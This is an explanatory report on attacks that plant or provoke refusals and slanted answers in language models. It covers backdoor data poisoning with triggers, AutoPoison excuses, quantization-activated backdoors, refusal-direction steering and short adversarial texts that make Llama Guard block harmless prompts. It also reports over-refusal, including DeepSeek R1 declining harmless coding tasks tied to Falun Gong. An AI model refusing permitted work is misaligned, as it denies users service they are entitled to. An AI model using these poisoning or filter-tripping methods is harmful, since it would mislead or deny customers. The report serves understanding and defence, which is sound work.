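# Targeted Refusal and Sentiment Steering: Attacks That Make a Language Model Refuse or Change Its Attitude

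## What the two attacks are

Targeted refusal and sentiment steering are attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. In targeted refusal, an attacker makes a model decline harmless requests whenever a certain cue appears. In sentiment steering, the cue makes the model's open-ended answers more favourable or more hostile. Both attacks are hard to notice because the model behaves as its makers intended when the cue is absent.

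A manufacturer that wants to hurt sales of a rival's coffee machine could use either attack on a retailer's online support assistant that is built on a language model. Under targeted refusal, the assistant apologizes and says it cannot help when a customer asks how to descale the machine, but it still answers questions about kettles and toasters properly. Under sentiment steering, the assistant answers every question fluently and to the point, but when a customer asks whether the machine would suit a small office, it brings up leaks, noise and awkward cleaning and leaves out the machine's strengths. The customer may not realize that anything is missing from the slanted answer, as they would with a refusal.

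### Where an outsider can interfere

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. The pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Fine-tuning makes it a better one by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In instruction tuning, this dataset pairs requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Developers also use fine-tuning for safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon.

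The developer then publishes the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, or keeps them and sells access over the internet. The retailer writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation. It probably also connects the model to a search over its manuals, stock lists and customer reviews. The software can then fetch relevant passages and give them to the model with the customer's question, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Separate filters may check the model's inputs and outputs and block anything classified as unsafe. Both these filters and the model's safety training are safeguards.

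Nearly all of these steps take in material from strangers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, describes how an attacker can exploit this as early as pretraining. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put new text there. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller, but more people handle them. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) assume an attacker who does not control the training itself but publishes a dataset that the developer adopts, or gets hired as an annotator.

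An attacker can also train a doctored model privately and upload it to a public repository, since many firms start from weights that someone else has put online. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour in a capable model without any training, by editing fewer than ten neurons. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as routes into coding agents. The payload there is malicious code, but the same routes could be used to plant a refusal or a negative tone.

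Once the retailer's assistant is running, an outsider normally cannot access its weights or system prompt, but can write some of the text it reads. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. They compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a web form passes typed text on as a command. A sentence in a customer review can therefore work as an instruction if it is addressed to the assistant rather than to shoppers.

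Companies already try something close to this. In 60 days of email traffic, security researchers at Microsoft found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that told the reader's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. The prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, and they targeted the assistant's memory, the notes that some assistants keep between conversations. Every sender was a real business, and one sold security products. These were attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. Researchers could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier.

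### Trigger, backdoor, data poisoning and prompt injection

The trigger is the cue that sets off the attacker's behaviour. It can be a word that no customer would type by chance, an ordinary phrase, a topic, or a document that the search fetches. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes triggers that depend on particular tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) from triggers that depend on meaning, such as any question about a given politician. Some attackers split the trigger into several keys, with one in the instruction and another in the text that the instruction refers to, and the behaviour appears only when all of them are present.

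A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in the model itself and that appears only when the trigger is present. One way to plant it is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters examples in the developer's training data. For the coffee machine, the attacker would pair ordinary questions about it with apologies or unflattering answers, and scatter these pairs among thousands of unrelated examples.

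Writers often conflate backdoor attacks with data poisoning. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, treat the backdoor attack as a special type of data poisoning. This doesn't fit well with the weight-editing attacks in their own list, since an attacker who edits weights need not touch the training data. Data poisoning also need not create a backdoor, because poisoned data can make a model worse in general without any trigger. Writers use "backdoor" even more loosely when the trigger is a topic. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that their attack is, strictly, "targeted poisoning", and that they call it a backdoor because it has a trigger. This report uses the term in the same broad sense.

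Prompt injection does not change the model. The attacker places instructions in text that the application adds to its trusted prompt, and the model follows them. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text comes from a document or web page instead of the user. The two routes differ in how long they last. If the retailer deletes the review, the injected refusal stops, unless the assistant has already saved the instruction to memory. A backdoor needs only the trigger in the input, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by a later owner, and others in which they survived additional safety training.

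One description covers both routes. Let *x* stand for everything that reaches the assistant in an exchange (system prompt, retrieved passages, the customer's question) and *f* for the assistant as a whole, filters included. Then

$$
f(x)=\begin{cases} y_{\text{normal}} & \text{if } x \text{ lacks the trigger}\\ y_{\text{attacker}} & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger.}\end{cases}
$$

In targeted refusal, the output the attacker wants can be a single stock apology. Sentiment steering has no such fixed text, since a model can criticize the same coffee machine in many different ways. Yan and colleagues therefore define the output as the answer the model would give if an instruction about tone were added to the end of the question. They call this "virtual prompt injection" in their title because nobody actually adds the instruction.

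The equation describes a perfect attack, but real attacks work only some of the time. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), for example, measures it separately on prompts with and without the trigger. The attacker wants the rate to be high with the trigger and, without it, no higher than in a model that has not been attacked.

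### How this differs from jailbreaking

In targeted refusal and sentiment steering, the user asks for something harmless and is harmed by someone else, who may have finished the attack months earlier. In jailbreaking, the better-known attack on language models, the attacker is the user, who words a prompt to get past the safeguards and obtain content they exist to withhold. Yan and colleagues take the threat of a planted bias seriously because it reaches well-meaning users, who far outnumber the bad users a jailbreak requires. Vassilev and colleagues draw a similar line between direct prompt injection, which comes from the main user, and indirect injection, which comes from a third party and often harms the main user.

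Protection against jailbreaks therefore does little to stop these attacks. A filter that looks for dangerous requests and answers won't detect them, because a question about descaling and an apology are both harmless. A stricter filter can even help an attacker who causes refusals by triggering it.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) names prompt refusal as a case in which the user may well be working with the attacker and enter the trigger on purpose. Other attacks depend on an honest user who sets them off unknowingly. The choice of trigger affects both who supplies it and how easily the attack is noticed. According to the glossary in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, a trigger has to be rare in normal operation so that users don't see the fault and become suspicious. A nonsense word meets that requirement, but no customer will type it, so somebody has to deliver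 it in a message or a document. Customers will often type a product's name themselves, but each one who does might notice the fault.

Even when an accomplice delivers the trigger, the attack does harm only if it affects someone else. An accomplice who asks a question and gets a refusal has harmed nobody. But if the retailer also uses the model to summarise each day's complaints, one complaint containing the trigger could make it refuse the whole batch, leaving staff without the summary they needed.

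### Availability and integrity

Security engineers distinguish between availability, which means that a service works when people need it, and integrity, which means that they can rely on its output. Targeted refusal is essentially an attack on availability, and Li and colleagues call it "a form of denial of service". Sentiment steering is an attack on integrity because the assistant answers every question but slants some of the answers.

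A refusal of this kind differs from the usual denial of service, in which an attacker floods a server until it stops responding. The retailer's servers run normally, replies arrive on time, and an uptime monitor registers no fault, but the model refuses to discuss one subject. NIST's concept of availability covers this case. Vassilev and colleagues define a breakdown of availability as a disruption of other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's outputs or functionality, and they include attacks that block only particular capabilities.

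Their index of attacks, however, has no entry for targeted refusal or sentiment steering, so the classification depends on the method. For generative models, the index lists data poisoning and prompt injection under both availability and integrity, but backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning only under integrity. Sentiment steering therefore counts as an integrity violation whichever method is used. A refusal caused by a hidden instruction in a review fits under availability, while an identically worded refusal caused by a backdoor belongs under integrity, although the customer with the coffee machine could not tell them apart.

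The omission may not deserve much weight, because since June 2025 the NIST web page for Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy has carried a notice of an error on the document page containing the availability list for generative models. The omission also has a plausible historical explanation. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* recounts that research on backdoors in language began with classifiers. A classifier always returns a label, so a backdoor could only make the label wrong, which is a failure of integrity, whereas a model that writes free text can also decline to answer.

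The integrity label also fits. NIST's definition requires that a system misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker, and a planted refusal does both. By violating the model's integrity, it denies the user the service. Xu and Parhi avoid the problem by sorting attacks mainly by the phase in which they occur, which puts every backdoor under training, whatever its effect on the user. For these two attacks, sorting by effect on the user is more useful because it separates a missing answer from a slanted one, however the attacker caused it.

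### What counts as an attack of this kind

A case counts as targeted refusal or sentiment steering only if there is a trigger, the request is harmless, and someone intends the result. Many unhelpful or one-sided answers don't qualify because no attacker is behind them.

A model that is negative about every product or refuses half of all requests is a poor model, but it doesn't meet the trigger condition because no particular cue sets off the behaviour. A tester can check for a trigger by asking the same question with and without the suspected cue, for instance about one company's coffee machine and then about a similar machine from another company.

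Researchers already require the request to be harmless when they score refusal backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) defines a success as an explicit refusal of a benign prompt. A model that declines to help build a weapon is doing what its developer trained it to do. For sentiment steering, the corresponding request is an open question that does not ask for a slant. A customer who asks for the most common complaints about a machine, and gets them, has no reason to suspect an attack.

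Intention is the hardest of the three to establish. Safety training can make a model decline harmless requests (over-refusal), and a filter can block a harmless request as unsafe (a false positive). Either can happen around one particular word and look exactly like a planted trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes a related problem, "natural" Trojans. Models learn false shortcuts from their training data (the report's example is that cows go with grass), and an attacker can potentially exploit such a shortcut just as if someone had planted it. The behaviour alone therefore does not prove an attack. Proof has to come from the behaviour's origin, such as a doctored dataset, edited weights or a hidden instruction on a page, or from evidence that someone found the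 weakness and fed the cue to other people's assistants.

The person who intends the result may be the model's own developer or operator. Yan and colleagues note that a developer could plant a bias in its own model to influence public opinion, and would prefer a backdoor to a written instruction because a leaked prompt or a review of the logs would expose the instruction. Operators also restrict their assistants for ordinary reasons. A retailer that tells its assistant not to discuss other shops' products intends those refusals too, but few people would call that an attack. A retailer that secretly has its assistant belittle a supplier it has quarrelled with is much closer to an attack, though it also uses the system prompt and has the same authority over the assistant.

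## Refusal planted by training

An attacker who wants the retailer's assistant to refuse questions about one coffee machine can train the refusal into the model beforehand. Li and colleagues, who presented their BackdoorLLM benchmark at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, describe such training in enough detail to follow step by step. They planted the same refusal in four open chat models from 2023 and 2024, using five triggers.

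### Building and training the backdoor

Li and colleagues sampled 500 instructions for training and 200 for testing from Stanford Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. A typical instruction asks for a summary of a passage or the name of a famous scientist. In the poisoned examples, they inserted a trigger into the instruction and replaced the answer with a fixed apology for being unable to follow the instruction. The clean examples had no trigger and kept a normal answer. Li and colleagues don't give the proportions of poisoned and clean examples for refusal, but they used 400 of each in the jailbreak version of the attack.

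The attack also depends on the clean examples. A model trained only on apologies learns to apologize for everything. When the training data also includes ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, the trigger is the only reliable difference between the two groups, so training pushes the model to use it.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the mixture with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap and very common method. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns, the new matrix is

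$$
W' = W + BA,
$$

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and *r* = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Afterwards the attacker can add *BA* to *W* and publish weights of the same size and shape as the original.

Training looks for the weights θ that minimize a sum of two losses:

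$$
\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c),y_c)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(f_\theta(x_b),y_b)\right].
$$

Here *x<sub>c</sub>* is a clean instruction and *y<sub>c</sub>* its normal answer, while *x<sub>b</sub>* is an instruction with the trigger and *y<sub>b</sub>* is the apology. Each loss is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability, so the first term keeps the model useful and the second trains it to refuse when the trigger appears. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset cannot choose λ, but can shift the balance by adding more of them.

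### Five triggers and their results

For the simplest of the five triggers, Li and colleagues placed a made-up word at a random point in the instruction. The second is a short opening phrase naming an AI company as the topic. They named this design after Yan and colleagues' virtual prompt injection, but the phrase comes before instructions on any subject, so the experiment tests a fixed string of words rather than a real topic. The third is an opening phrase with the current year. One of the remaining designs puts a randomly chosen one of these three cues in each instruction, and the other puts all three in separate places in the same instruction.

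The table gives the percentage of test prompts that each model refused with the trigger, and in brackets the percentage without it.

| Trigger | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 94.50 (2.50) | 91.50 (0.50) | 91.59 (0.00) | 92.10 (0.10) |
| Company phrase | 98.99 (0.50) | 90.89 (0.55) | 93.41 (0.51) | 92.39 (0.30) |
| Date phrase | 54.91 (0.70) | 93.33 (0.45) | 45.23 (0.00) | 58.28 (0.10) |
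| One of the three | 89.90 (2.55) | 92.72 (3.50) | 90.58 (0.51) | 95.87 (0.60) |
| All three together | 82.16 (0.50) | 82.15 (0.00) | 89.63 (0.33) | 87.78 (0.40) |
| Average with trigger | 84.09 | 90.12 | 82.09 | 85.28 |

Two of these averages differ from those in the paper's main table. The five Llama-2-7B values average 84.09, the figure Li and colleagues use in their table of defences, but the main table lists 92.09. The Llama-3-8B values average 82.09, while the main table lists 82.70.

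Before the poisoned training, the original models refused at most 1.25% of the prompts with triggers, so the triggers themselves do not cause refusals. Without a trigger, the backdoored models answered almost as often as the original models. The small differences in the table mean little, because with 200 test prompts chance alone can move a rate of 90% by about four points either way. The decimals are even less meaningful, since a rate of 98.99% cannot come from exactly 200 prompts.

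The date phrase worked on 93% of prompts in Llama-2-13B but on only 45% to 58% in the other three models, a gap too large to be chance. When discussing sentiment steering, Li and colleagues suggest that numbers have too little distinct meaning for a model to link a behaviour to them, but their own refusal results don't fit this explanation well. When they trained with one randomly chosen cue per instruction, the other three models refused 90% to 96% of the time. If a third of those test prompts contained the date phrase, it must have worked at least 70% of the time on each model, even if the other two cues never failed. These models can therefore learn the date phrase, and something went wrong when they were trained on it alone. In the paper's example of a successful refusal, the phrase also names a different year from the one in the set-up, so the phrases used in training and testing may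 not always have matched.

On all four models, the attack worked less often with all three cues together than with either the made-up word or the company phrase alone.

Models trained to refuse in this way are easy to obtain. On Hugging Face, a public repository for models and datasets, the BackdoorLLM project lists five such versions of Llama-2-13B, each with a different trigger. The project labels them openly in their names, but an attacker would not.

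### Refusals that give a reason

A customer who gets the same apology several times in a row may suspect a fault. Shu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, had already built a less conspicuous kind of refusal with a method called AutoPoison. The attacker takes an ordinary question from a training set, asks a second language model to explain why it cannot answer, and saves the original question with that explanation, leaving out the request for a refusal. Anyone inspecting the example sees a plain question followed by a fluent, relevant refusal. Shu and colleagues call a refusal that gives a reason an "informative refusal".

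Shu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the excuses and poisoned between 1% and 10% of a training dataset of 52,000 instructions, or roughly 520 to 5,200 examples. They attacked Meta's open OPT models, which ranged from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on about 15,000 human-written instructions from a different source, so the models could not simply repeat excuses from training.

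The models gave new excuses for refusing. When asked which US state is the largest, one said it had no access to current information. When asked how to fix an air conditioner, a model said it had no access to the appliance. The middle-sized of the three models, with 1.3 billion parameters, learned to refuse fastest. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a cautious assistant while it wrote the excuses made the attack stronger.

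For comparison, Shu and colleagues (2023) also poisoned the data with a single stock apology, modelled on refusals already in the dataset. This was the weaker attack. As the apology's share of the training data grew, the models gave fewer informative refusals, because they learned to decline without giving a reason. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which extends targeted refusal to models that read images as well as text, uses the same apology as its target, and Li and colleagues' apology is nearly identical.

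The stock apology was also easier to spot. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values mean more fluent text. The original answers scored 3.90, the tailored excuses 3.68 and the stock apology 8.32. For relevance to the question, where higher is better, the scores were 0.62, 0.59 and 0.04 respectively. A developer who checks only for fluency and relevance would find nothing odd in the excuses.

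A developer who checks the training data for helpfulness might notice the poisoned examples. When Shu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the data, clean answers averaged 8.07 and the excuses used as poison averaged 4.36. They reply that the excuses would still be hard to spot, because clean answers also vary a great deal in quality and the excuses are scattered among many more of them. Their evidence that the poisoned models kept their other abilities is weaker than it looks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.39% before poisoning and 25.36% after it. Each question has four options, so the model did about as well as guessing both times and had little ability to lose.

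AutoPoison's refusals have no trigger. Shu and colleagues poisoned questions of all kinds, and the resulting models became less helpful in general, so this is an attack on availability but not targeted refusal. An attacker could combine the two designs by writing excuses only for questions about the coffee machine and leaving other answers unchanged.

### Refusals that appear after compression

Other researchers have reused Shu and colleagues' poisoned data to plant refusals that stay hidden until somebody compresses the model. Quantization, the usual method of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values. Many slightly different weights therefore round to the same value. Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, turned this into an attack in three steps:

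1. The attacker trains the model to refuse, using only the 5,200 poisoned examples.
2. For every weight that quantization will round, the attacker calculates the interval within which the rounded value stays the same.
3. The attacker trains the model on the original, helpful answers, but keeps each of these weights inside its interval.

The full-precision model behaves normally, but quantizing it recreates the refusing model produced in the first step. Egashira and colleagues tested two small models, Phi-2 and Gemma-2b, on 1,500 instructions. At full precision, both models gave informative refusals to less than 1% of the instructions. After quantization, Phi-2 refused 23.4% to 29.3% and Gemma-2b refused 25.9% to 39.1%, depending on the quantization method.

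*Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the attack to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on ordinary computers. The attacked Llama 3.1-8B refused 1.5% of harmless requests at full precision, while its quantized versions refused 21.7% to 29.3%. The original model refused 0.7%. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) adapts the idea to pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting the weights that seem to matter least.

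Egashira and colleagues report refusal rates well above those of Shu and colleagues and conclude that quantization is the stronger attack. The comparison isn't quite fair, since their attacker controls the whole training run and uses only poisoned examples in the first step, whereas Shu and colleagues' attacker contributes at most a tenth of somebody else's data. Quantization does add concealment. The retailer could test the downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, compress it to save money and only then have an assistant that refuses to help a quarter of its customers. Nothing in a customer's question triggers these refusals, so they too fall outside the definition of targeted refusal.

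### Why refusal is easy to plant

Li and colleagues' attack trains the model to produce the same refusal sentence when the trigger appears, whatever the question. Once the model has written the opening words, the rest follows almost automatically, so it mainly has to learn when to begin. Li and colleagues describe this as a strong and consistent mapping between trigger and output. Their triggers were much less reliable at changing the tone of open-ended answers.

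Chat models have also learned to refuse well before any attack. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied what happens inside 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, when they decline a request. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to its values. One can picture the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

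Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the end of the instruction. They averaged the harmful cases (μ) and the harmless cases (ν) and took the difference:

$$
r = \mu - \nu .
$$

They calculated this for every layer and for several token positions, and kept the version that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. The result is the "refusal direction". To test it, they added *r* to the residual stream while the model read harmless requests from Alpaca, the same collection that Li and colleagues later poisoned:

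$$
x' = x + r .
$$

When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction *r* to the models' activations *x*, the models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers also erased the direction by subtracting from *x* its component along *r*, and the models then answered many harmful requests that they would normally have refused.

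The prompt in the yoga experiment was innocent, and nobody had trained the model to refuse it. Altering the model's internal activity was enough to make it refuse outright and invent a reason. Training a backdoor may therefore only require linking the trigger to a response the model already has. This is an inference, since Arditi and colleagues did not study backdoors, but *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* offers some support. It reports that refusal backdoors resisted attempts to suppress them by altering the model's internal activity. It proposes that this is because they overlap with the model's legitimate safety mechanisms and may reuse existing circuitry.

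Later work has weakened the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested this on two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, with a sentiment-steering backdoor. Adding the refusal direction while the models answered harmful requests raised refusals from about 1% to 34% on Gemma and 38% on Qwen, while adding random directions never raised them above 9.4%. Erasing the refusal direction cut refusals on Gemma from 95.3% to 48.4%, and erasing three more directions along with it cut them to 18.0%.

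*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Safety refusals are more like one another than like refusals given because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Arditi and colleagues derived their direction from harmful requests, so it may fit planted refusals less well, since both the stock apology and AutoPoison's excuses give inability as the reason. The difference may matter little in practice, because pushing a model along any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core that all kinds of refusal share.

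*Minionese* (2026) reviews experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. A trigger could in principle act on the refusal signal alone, making the model refuse a question about descaling even though its harmfulness signal still marks the question as harmless.

### Refusal triggers that nobody planted

Safety training can create triggers by accident, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains. Developers teach a model to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals, but harmful requests also contain many harmless words. For example, someone may ask for help faking customer testimonials and creating a video in the same request. Training links the refusal to the whole request, so the model may later refuse to help with harmless videos.

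Safety training uses almost the same objective as the backdoor attack. Xue and colleagues write it as α times the loss on harmful requests plus 1 − α times the loss on harmless ones. Dividing by 1 − α gives Li and colleagues' formula with λ = α/(1 − α), apart from how each paper averages over examples. Both objectives train the model to refuse one group of prompts and answer another normally, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the two groups. The backdoor attacker makes sure that the distinguishing feature is the trigger, whereas the safety trainer can only hope that the model learns to distinguish them by harm.

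To measure how often safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests by accident, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each harmful training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally and securely. They then gave these rewritten requests to a version of Llama 3 with most of its refusals removed. It refused 3.63% of them before safety training, all of them after training on harmful requests alone (α = 1), and 71.37% after training that also included harmless examples (α = 0.2).

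The model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training data. At α = 0.2, it refused 45.38% of loosely related paraphrases, which kept only the general purpose of the request. An accidental trigger of this kind covers a range of related meanings, whereas the triggers in BackdoorLLM are fixed strings that are either in the prompt or not. Refusals might well decline just as gradually for a planted trigger that consists of a topic, so how sharply they drop off is not a reliable sign of an attack.

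The harmless examples in ordinary safety training do not necessarily stop a model from refusing harmless requests. When Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 Alpaca examples for this purpose, the Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of grade-school maths problems. When they instead used 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful training data, it refused 0.99%. On a general set of harmless requests, the same change reduced refusals from 57.22% to 21.11%, still well above the 5% rate before safety training. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for a list of stock phrases, so the exact rates depend on which phrases they chose, but that choice hardly affects the large drop on maths problems.

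Nobody intended these refusals, so they count as over-refusal. To cause them deliberately, an attacker might only need to contribute harmful requests to a safety dataset that all mention one company's coffee machine, each with a proper refusal. If the effect works for brand names as it does for videos and filing cabinets, the model would start to decline ordinary questions about the machine, even though every example in the dataset would look correct. Xue and colleagues did not test this.

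### Refusal as the developer's policy

Developers can also restrict a model on purpose. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* includes "password-locking", in which a model responds fully only if the prompt contains a password. The training resembles that of a refusal backdoor, except that the cue unlocks full responses instead of triggering a refusal. A developer might use password-locking openly to control access.

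CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) documents a harder case. The US security company tested several models, including DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It gave each model 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail in the system prompt, the organization the code was for. With 121 variants and five attempts at each prompt, every model received 30,250 requests. When the code was for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it.

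CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, without DeepSeek's app or online service, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning sometimes described the group as sensitive, then turned to the technical question and set out a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but the final answer was a one-sentence apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch".

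A split between reasoning and answer, where the model plans to help but then refuses, fits what *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports about reasoning models in general. The paper found that refusal depended on both the written reasoning and the model's internal activity, and that each could influence the outcome separately.

R1's behaviour meets two of the three conditions for targeted refusal, since mentioning the group sets it off and the programming tasks are harmless. It is unclear whether R1 meets the third condition, intent. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish what caused the differences it found in the security of R1's code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply with Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Even if DeepSeek did so, it may have meant to block only political discussion of Falun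 Gong. Refusals learned this way could easily spread to any request that mentions the group, including one for a login page, through the mechanism that Xue and colleagues describe. The 45% rate is equally consistent with a deliberate ban that works imperfectly and with an accidental side effect of a narrower ban. DeepSeek's refusal training examples, if there were any, could show which it was.

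## Refusal provoked through filters, documents and reserved strings

An attacker who cannot train the retailer's model can still make it refuse, without changing its weights, by getting certain text into its input. The text may cause a safety filter to misclassify a harmless question as dangerous, or it may be in a document that the assistant retrieves. Until the spring of 2026, it could also be a test string that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published in its documentation.

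### Tripping a safety filter

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for a short text that makes a safeguard block harmless requests, the opposite of a jailbreak, which gets harmful requests past it. Their main target was Llama Guard, a series of open filter models that label conversations safe or unsafe.

In their scenario, the user works through a program that wraps each question in a prompt template and sends the result to a server. The attacker hides the blocking text in the template, so it accompanies every question. Let *m<sub>u</sub>* be the user's question, *m<sub>t</sub>* the template and *f* the filter, with 1 meaning unsafe. The attacker wants an altered template *g(m<sub>t</sub>)* such that, for every harmless question,

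$$
f(m_u \oplus m_t)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad f(m_u \oplus g(m_t))=1,
$$

where ⊕ joins two pieces of text.

Zhang and colleagues consider four attackers:

- A white-box attacker can alter the template and also has the filter's weights, which anyone can download for an open model.
- A black-box attacker can alter the template but can only send the system queries and read its replies.
- A poisoner cannot reach the template but can add examples to the fine-tuning data.
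- A poisoner with a backdoor does both, and puts a trigger in the template.

An attacker might reach the template by exploiting a bug in the user's software. Zhang and colleagues use AnythingLLM, a framework for building assistants, as a case study. A public database listed 46 vulnerabilities in it, most involving illegal access to files. An attacker who can rewrite a user's files could do far more harm than causing refusals, but Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals are harder to notice than a crash. Phishing is easier, since people often copy templates from online articles and an attacker can write such an article.

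### Searching for a short blocking text

The search begins with an openly harmful request, which the filter reliably blocks, and alters it step by step. In each round, the program tries 24 substitutions of single tokens and 8 deletions. It discards any version that blocks too few of a dozen harmless test prompts and keeps the version with the lowest loss. With the filter's weights, it can calculate which substitutions are most likely to help. The loss of a text *a* is

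$$
L(a)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(m\oplus a),\,t\big)+w_1\,\mathrm{len}(a)^2+w_2\,\mathrm{sim}(a,a_0).
$$

*M* is the set of harmless test prompts and *t* is the verdict "unsafe". The cross-entropy CE is small when the filter gives that verdict a high probability. The second term penalizes length in characters, and the third penalizes similarity in meaning to the harmful request *a<sub>0</sub>* that the search started from. A 30-character text can therefore score better than a text of several lines that blocks every prompt, even if the shorter one blocks slightly fewer.

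Zhang and colleagues set *w<sub>1</sub>* to 0.0001 and *w<sub>2</sub>* to 0.1. At these settings, the length penalty is 3.2 for a text of 179 characters and 0.16 for a text of 40, while the similarity penalty hardly exceeds 0.1. The search therefore mainly reduces length until the text is already short. On Llama Guard 3, an older search method that optimizes only for the effect produced texts averaging 179 characters, and the new method cut the average to 40.

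The third term is a poor measure of how innocent the text looks. A jumble of words is far in meaning from the original request, but it would look out of place to anyone who opened the template. In the paper's worked example, the final jumble still contains the name of a violent crime. With this text attached, Llama Guard 3 classified a logic puzzle about assigning seven employees to departments as child exploitation. Zhang and colleagues also ran searches that excluded a list of toxic words. On Llama Guard 3, the resulting texts were longer, at 49 characters instead of 30, and worked just as well.

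The table gives the percentage of harmless test prompts that each safeguard blocked, depending on where the text was placed. Vicuna is an open chat model that relies on its own safety training, as the GPT models do here. Each figure is an average over 20 runs of the attack.

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Text at the end | Text at the start | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Weights | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
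| Llama Guard 2 | Weights | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weights | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | Weights | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1 | 86.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

When the attacker had the model's weights and put the adversarial text at the end of the prompt, success on Llama Guard 3 ranged from 97.4% to 98.9%, whichever words the search was allowed to use. Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to attack, with average success across all seven white-box settings rising from 75.5% on the original to 89.5% on Llama Guard 2 and 93.2% on Llama Guard 3. The attack worked best on short questions, which are most of what a shop's chatbot receives.

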